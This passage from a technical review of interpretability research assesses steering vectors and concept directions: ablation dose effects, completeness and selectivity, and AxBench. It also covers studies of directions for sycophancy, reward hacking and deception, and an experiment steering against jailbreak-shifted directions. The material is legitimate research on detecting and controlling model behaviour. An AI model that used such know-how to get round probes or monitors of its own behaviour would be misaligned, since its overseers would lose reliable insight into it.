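A dose can have a substantial effect and still be too small to change the model's answer. GPT-2's score for the correct name is about 3.5 higher on average than its score for the other name, which makes the correct name 33 times as likely. Removing 47% of that gap leaves about 1.9, so the correct name is still more than six times as likely and accuracy wouldn't change. Larger doses can change the answer, but they also cause more general disruption, so researchers should compare several doses with matched controls.

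Floor and ceiling effects hide changes in a similar way. If a model refuses none of the requests in a test, ablating a refusal direction can't lower the refusal rate. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, Qwen was already 98.4% accurate when the user was right, so steering could barely improve its accuracy.

A direction with a large effect can also fail a demanding control. Luo and colleagues constructed directions with known cosines to ∇s. Those with a cosine of 0.15 had 93% of the concept direction's effect but didn't reliably exceed the 95th percentile of all three comparison kinds, and only those with a cosine of 0.20 did. Before treating a negative result as evidence that a direction is unused, researchers should check that their test can detect a direction known to work.

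### Completeness and selectivity

Ablation results can be hard to interpret because an ablation may change nothing if it fails to remove the concept, or change a lot if it also damages something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures both problems with validation probes trained separately from the probes used to intervene.

Completeness measures whether the intervention changed the target property as intended. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention and P* the intended ones. For an intervention that sets a new value,

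completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For removal, P* gives all k possible values equal probability, and the formula multiplies δ by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

Selectivity measures whether another property stayed the same:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well just by being selective.

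Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where it must choose between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural and were meant to preserve the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). The table shows four of their six methods at the last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
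|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push the activation to the other side of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: change the activation until a non-linear probe predicts the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: repeatedly remove the directions of linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: remove an optimised set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the removal procedure from *Null It Out*. Its completeness of 0.33 means that after removal, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. If BERT's choice of verb had stayed the same after removal, that would have been poor evidence that BERT ignores the subject's number. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, yet in most settings it reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero.

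No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same criteria to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its own method achieved perfect completeness.

The low scores for removal may partly reflect how it was measured. Every English subject in these sentences is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations with no grammatical number, and their predictions for such activations may be unreliable. Selectivity also covers only the properties researchers choose to measure.

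Despite these limits, completeness could help detect the illusion described earlier. After the swap along v, h₁ is 0 and s is still −1, so a validation probe that read both would still classify the statement as false, even though the model answers "True". This mismatch would suggest that the intervention had bypassed the model's representation of truth.

### An effect does not settle the name

If a direction has a larger effect than matched alternatives, and the effect reverses when the direction's sign is flipped, that is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction on the prompts tested. If ablation and swapping also have the expected effects while keeping activations in their normal range, the model probably relies on the direction in ordinary use. But the direction could still represent something other than the concept it is named after.

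Luo and colleagues' direction against sycophancy could represent correcting factual errors or just opposing the user. To find out which, they rebuilt the direction in Qwen and DeepSeek from a different set of statements and tested it on 64 facts, each presented once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They scored each model's answers in two ways.

In all four, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as one would expect from a direction for disagreeing with the user. A researcher who tested only cases where the user was wrong would have counted all four as successes.

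These directions could also represent saying "No", because the positive answer in the pairs used to build them always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Pairs in which the positive answer begins with "Yes" half the time would remove this confound.

According to human ratings of the models' written answers, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and didn't make it less accurate when the user was right. This supports naming the direction "factual correction", although both of DeepSeek's scores had pointed to "opposition". In Qwen the improvement was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The best name for the direction may therefore depend on the model and on how researchers measure its behaviour.

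## Studies across many concepts: do the statistics predict which directions work?

A statistic that can't prove a direction is real might still be useful for ranking directions. If behaviours with high scores usually steer well and those with low scores don't, a researcher can compute the scores first and run the more demanding intervention experiments only on the promising candidates. Testing this requires many concepts, because a correlation over a handful of them is weak evidence.

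### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

The best evidence for such a ranking comes from Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. For each dataset, they recorded Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at layer 13 on answers that match the behaviour and on answers that don't, and took the difference of means over 250 questions. They then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in

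M = score(matching answer) − score(other answer)

On average the vectors raised M, as intended, but they lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two statistics predicted how well steering worked on a dataset, namely directional agreement (the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector) and d-prime along the steering vector. Datasets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way, and Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that these rank correlations were statistically significant. In the six most steerable datasets, steering raised M by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the type of prompt used to extract the vector. A rise of 2.1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about eight. In the six least steerable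 datasets, the pair differences were widely scattered and steering pushed about half of the questions the wrong way.

The result is plausible. Steering adds the same vector to every question, so it should work best when the difference between the two answers is nearly the same for every question.

### What else could produce the correlation

Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vectors. Braun and colleagues added the raw mean difference m, without rescaling it. If every pair difference has length L, then

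directional agreement = ‖m‖ / L

If the differences have length 10, a dataset with an agreement of 0.6 gives a steering vector of length 6, and one with an agreement of 0.3 gives a vector of length 3. The first vector pushes twice as hard, so it could have twice the effect even if the two directions were equally good. The thesis also found that the more steerable datasets had longer differences, which widens the gap in vector length. Doubling a small push doubles each shift without reversing it, so vector length is a poorer explanation for the share of questions pushed the wrong way. This makes reliability the more convincing of the two outcomes.

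As a second test, the thesis compares seven types of extraction prompt, some of which add an instruction or worked examples that encourage or discourage the behaviour. With an instruction and no answer filled in, a vector from 10 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the data, while the standard prompt needed about 150 pairs on most datasets. But no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. An instruction repeated in every pair adds the same component to every difference, which raises agreement whether or not that component helps with steering. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but not for choosing the format.

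Vectors from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and some were negative, so the vectors aren't interchangeable.

The thesis also measured d-prime along the directions of a logistic probe and of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that takes the groups' covariance into account. Both separated the two groups almost completely, even in datasets where steering worked badly. By Cover's theorem, this was inevitable with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Across datasets, d-prime along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with d-prime along the difference of means. The finding about d-prime is therefore most reliable for the difference of means, which isn't fitted to separate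 the groups.

All of this evidence comes from one model released in 2023, and the steering tests use questions from the same datasets that produced the vectors. A cue that runs through a whole dataset would raise agreement, d-prime and the steering effect together. In the published examples from the dataset on accepting changes to goals, the matching answer always agrees to what the user proposes. A direction for agreeing with the user would therefore score well on all three measures, even though it isn't specifically about goals.

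### AxBench: ranking methods instead of behaviours

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for extracting concept directions, using 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and each method learned from 144 labelled examples. The detection test included texts that use a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they added each direction while the model followed unrelated instructions. Another language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0.

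The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature with the highest training AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
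| SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on the positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Across the eight methods that add a vector, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.29, which could easily arise by chance with so few methods. The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but its steering score is less than half as high. AUROC is also a poor way to choose the layer to steer at. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means had almost the same AUROC at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178.

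The two SAE rows come closest to a direct test of screening. Choosing the feature by AUROC instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection. Steering didn't improve at all, and Wu and colleagues write that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering".

The last PCA row has a simpler explanation. All the texts in that version contain the concept, so centring them subtracts the concept itself, as it did in repeng.

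These results are consistent with those of Braun and colleagues, who kept the extractor fixed and varied the behaviour. The difference of means isn't optimised for separation, so its d-prime partly reflects how consistently the model represents the behaviour. A probe's AUROC can rise without any improvement in steering, because the probe is trained to separate the classes. A score can therefore be informative about concepts when the extractor is fixed, but misleading for comparing extractors.

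### A thousand concepts from synthetic stories

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of difference-of-means directions, covering 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. Two language models wrote about 2 million stories for roughly $500. Each story is paired with another that has the same setting and characters but expresses the opposite concept. The researchers extracted vectors from six versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

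Accurate classification needed far fewer stories than a stable direction did. With 8 stories for each side of a pair, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two independently extracted directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Vectors from matched halves of the full set, with 500 stories for each side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. The cosine was lower, about 0.87, between vectors from stories written by different language models, although each vector still classified the other's stories almost perfectly.

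The vectors also steer the models' responses. Scherbakov and colleagues adapted AxBench's scoring and obtained averages of 1.18 to 1.27 at the best layer and strength for each model. The difference of means scored 0.239 in AxBench, but the scores can't be compared directly because Scherbakov and colleagues used prompts about the concept's theme, which let a response express the concept and still follow the instruction. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's responses became repetitive when steered towards the second concept in each pair.

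Correlating split-half agreement with the steering score across the collection's 1,035 pairs could test the claim by Braun and colleagues on almost 30 times as many concepts as their study used. But most of the statistics are close to their maximum. If nearly every direction has an AUROC above 0.99, small differences in AUROC are unlikely to predict much about steering. Agreement between small samples varies more, so it would be a better candidate predictor.

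### Vocabulary and neighbouring concepts

Near-perfect classification of the stories is weak evidence that a direction represents the named concept, because the words alone are enough to tell the stories apart. A classifier that only compares the frequencies of words and two-word phrases separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. AxBench has the same weakness, since simple word counts reached 0.914 there.

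Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether their vectors depend on such words. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns and extracted the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. They conclude that the vectors capture the concept and not just its vocabulary. The test rules out dependence on a few highly distinctive words, but hundreds of less distinctive ones remain in the stories. The test would be more convincing if the word-frequency classifier had failed on the edited stories while the vectors stayed the same.

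Repeated extractions also agree less when the two sides of a concept have similar word frequencies, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 in magnitude. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation are among the lowest 5% for agreement in every model. A researcher who kept only the concepts with the highest agreement would therefore tend to keep those whose two sides differ in vocabulary and discard some that matter most for safety.

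A direction can also be stable and steer well but be hard to tell apart from similar ones. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference. The split-half agreement is higher than that, so they are distinguishable directions rather than two noisy estimates of one. But a judge who looks only for warmth would probably give the empathy vector a good score too. About two-thirds of a typical vector's squared length lies in six shared directions, the largest of which runs roughly from good to bad. To show that steering is specific to warmth, one would have to score the same responses for empathy, care and general positivity as well.

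For every concept and model, a language model judge confirmed at least one example of the concept among the real conversations and web pages that the vector ranked highest, though this is a low bar. Overall, the judge accepted 49% to 54% of these top-ranked texts. Interpreting this share requires the acceptance rate for texts ranked highest by unrelated directions, which could be high for a broad concept such as formality.

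An experiment on jailbreaks gives better evidence that some of the directions affect the model's behavior, because it compares them with random directions. The researchers found the vectors along which a jailbreak shifted the activations most, and steered against them. In Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score of the responses fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with a fall to 0.377 for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. A statistic computed from activations therefore picked out useful directions, though the result doesn't establish that each is labeled correctly.

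### Where the difference of means fails

An extractor can do well on average but badly on some concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared the difference of means with logistic regression on 17 concepts in six models. Both methods used the same 400 training examples and 100 test examples at the same layer, and the two texts in each pair were always either both in the training set or both in the test set.

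Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. In 54 of the 102 combinations of model and concept, the difference of means reached 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 where the difference of means fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. These low scores were concentrated in deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. For the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as it did on the average concept, so the activations contained the information, but the difference of means did not recover it well. A low d-prime along the difference of means therefore doesn't show that a model fails to represent a concept linearly.

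Henry also compared the difference of means with uncentred PCA on the pair differences. On average their AUROCs differed by less than 0.01, but the gap depended strongly on the cosine between the two directions. PCA's AUROC was 0.003 lower when the cosine was at least 0.99, and 0.139 lower when it was below 0.90. This fits the earlier algebra for uncentred PCA, in which a large nuisance pulls PC1 away from m. The cosine is therefore a quick check for a nuisance that averages out across pairs, but it does not detect a confound that is the same in every pair.

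### Choosing a layer

Researchers also use these statistics to choose which layer to intervene on. A common choice is the layer where the two groups are furthest apart. Henry compared this with a later layer, just after the region where the separation peaks. In 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%), removing the concept direction at the later layer reduced the separation at the end of the network more than removing it where the groups are furthest apart.

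The paper first attributed this to the direction having stopped rotating by then, but a better control ruled that out. The chosen layers did better than the same number of other layers at similar depths only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. An earlier version of the control had given 94.5%, but it removed the direction at several layers in one condition and at a single layer in the other. Intervening later probably helps because fewer layers remain to restore the concept. The paper also measured separation in the final activations, not the model's behaviour, so even the 69% doesn't show which layer is best for steering.

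Scherbakov and colleagues had more success with a statistic based on what each layer adds. They measured how much every attention and MLP block writes along the final concept direction while the model reads the stories, then used a formula to estimate how much the later blocks would amplify a vector added at a given layer. The formula predicted that steering would work best at layer 19 in Qwen3-8B, 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. According to the judge, steering expressed the concept most strongly at layers 19, 14 and 22. Across the layers tested, the rank correlations between prediction and result were 0.91 to 0.96. The formula therefore predicts a behavioural outcome from recorded activations, more precisely than AUROC did in AxBench. It still needs testing on new models, because the study covered only three and neighbouring layers give similar results.

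### Using the statistics as a screen

Split-half agreement helps researchers decide whether an intervention experiment is worth running yet. With 250 pairs per concept, Henry found an average agreement of 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.966 to 0.975 in seven other models. Removing the estimated direction from Gemma left a classifier's AUROC at 0.95, while doing the same in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. Someone who saw only the ablation might have concluded that Gemma has no direction for these concepts, when the estimate was too noisy.

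The formula from the section on repeated extraction tells a researcher how much more data to collect. Write it as

agreement = 1 / (1 + c/n), with c = tr S / ‖m‖²

where n is the number of pairs in each half. Henry gives median values of c of about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 takes 19c pairs, or about 930 for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. Scherbakov and colleagues found that even a pilot with 8 stories for each side gives a useful early indication. Across concepts, the AUROC from such a pilot had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how well larger samples agreed.

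Agreement among pair differences can also reveal mistakes in the data. In Henry's original dataset, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, data theft, had reversed labels. This mix of reversed and correct pairs shortens the average difference to 44% of its proper length and cuts the mean cosine between differences to about a fifth of what it would be with correct labels. A value that low is a good reason to read the pairs. If all the labels had been reversed, the mean cosine would have stayed the same.

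In all these uses, a bad score leads to more data or a closer look, and a good score leads to an intervention experiment. It matters little for that purpose whether the direction has the right name, but a researcher who wants to use the direction to detect deception needs the name to be right, and the statistics can't replace reading the examples. Henry reports that 31 people rated a sample of the contrast pairs. For moral valence, causation and deception, many pairs compared the concept with its opposite rather than its absence. The supposedly neutral texts for moral valence described morally bad acts, and the raters clearly approved none of the ten sampled pairs. The pairs still separated cleanly and gave stable directions.
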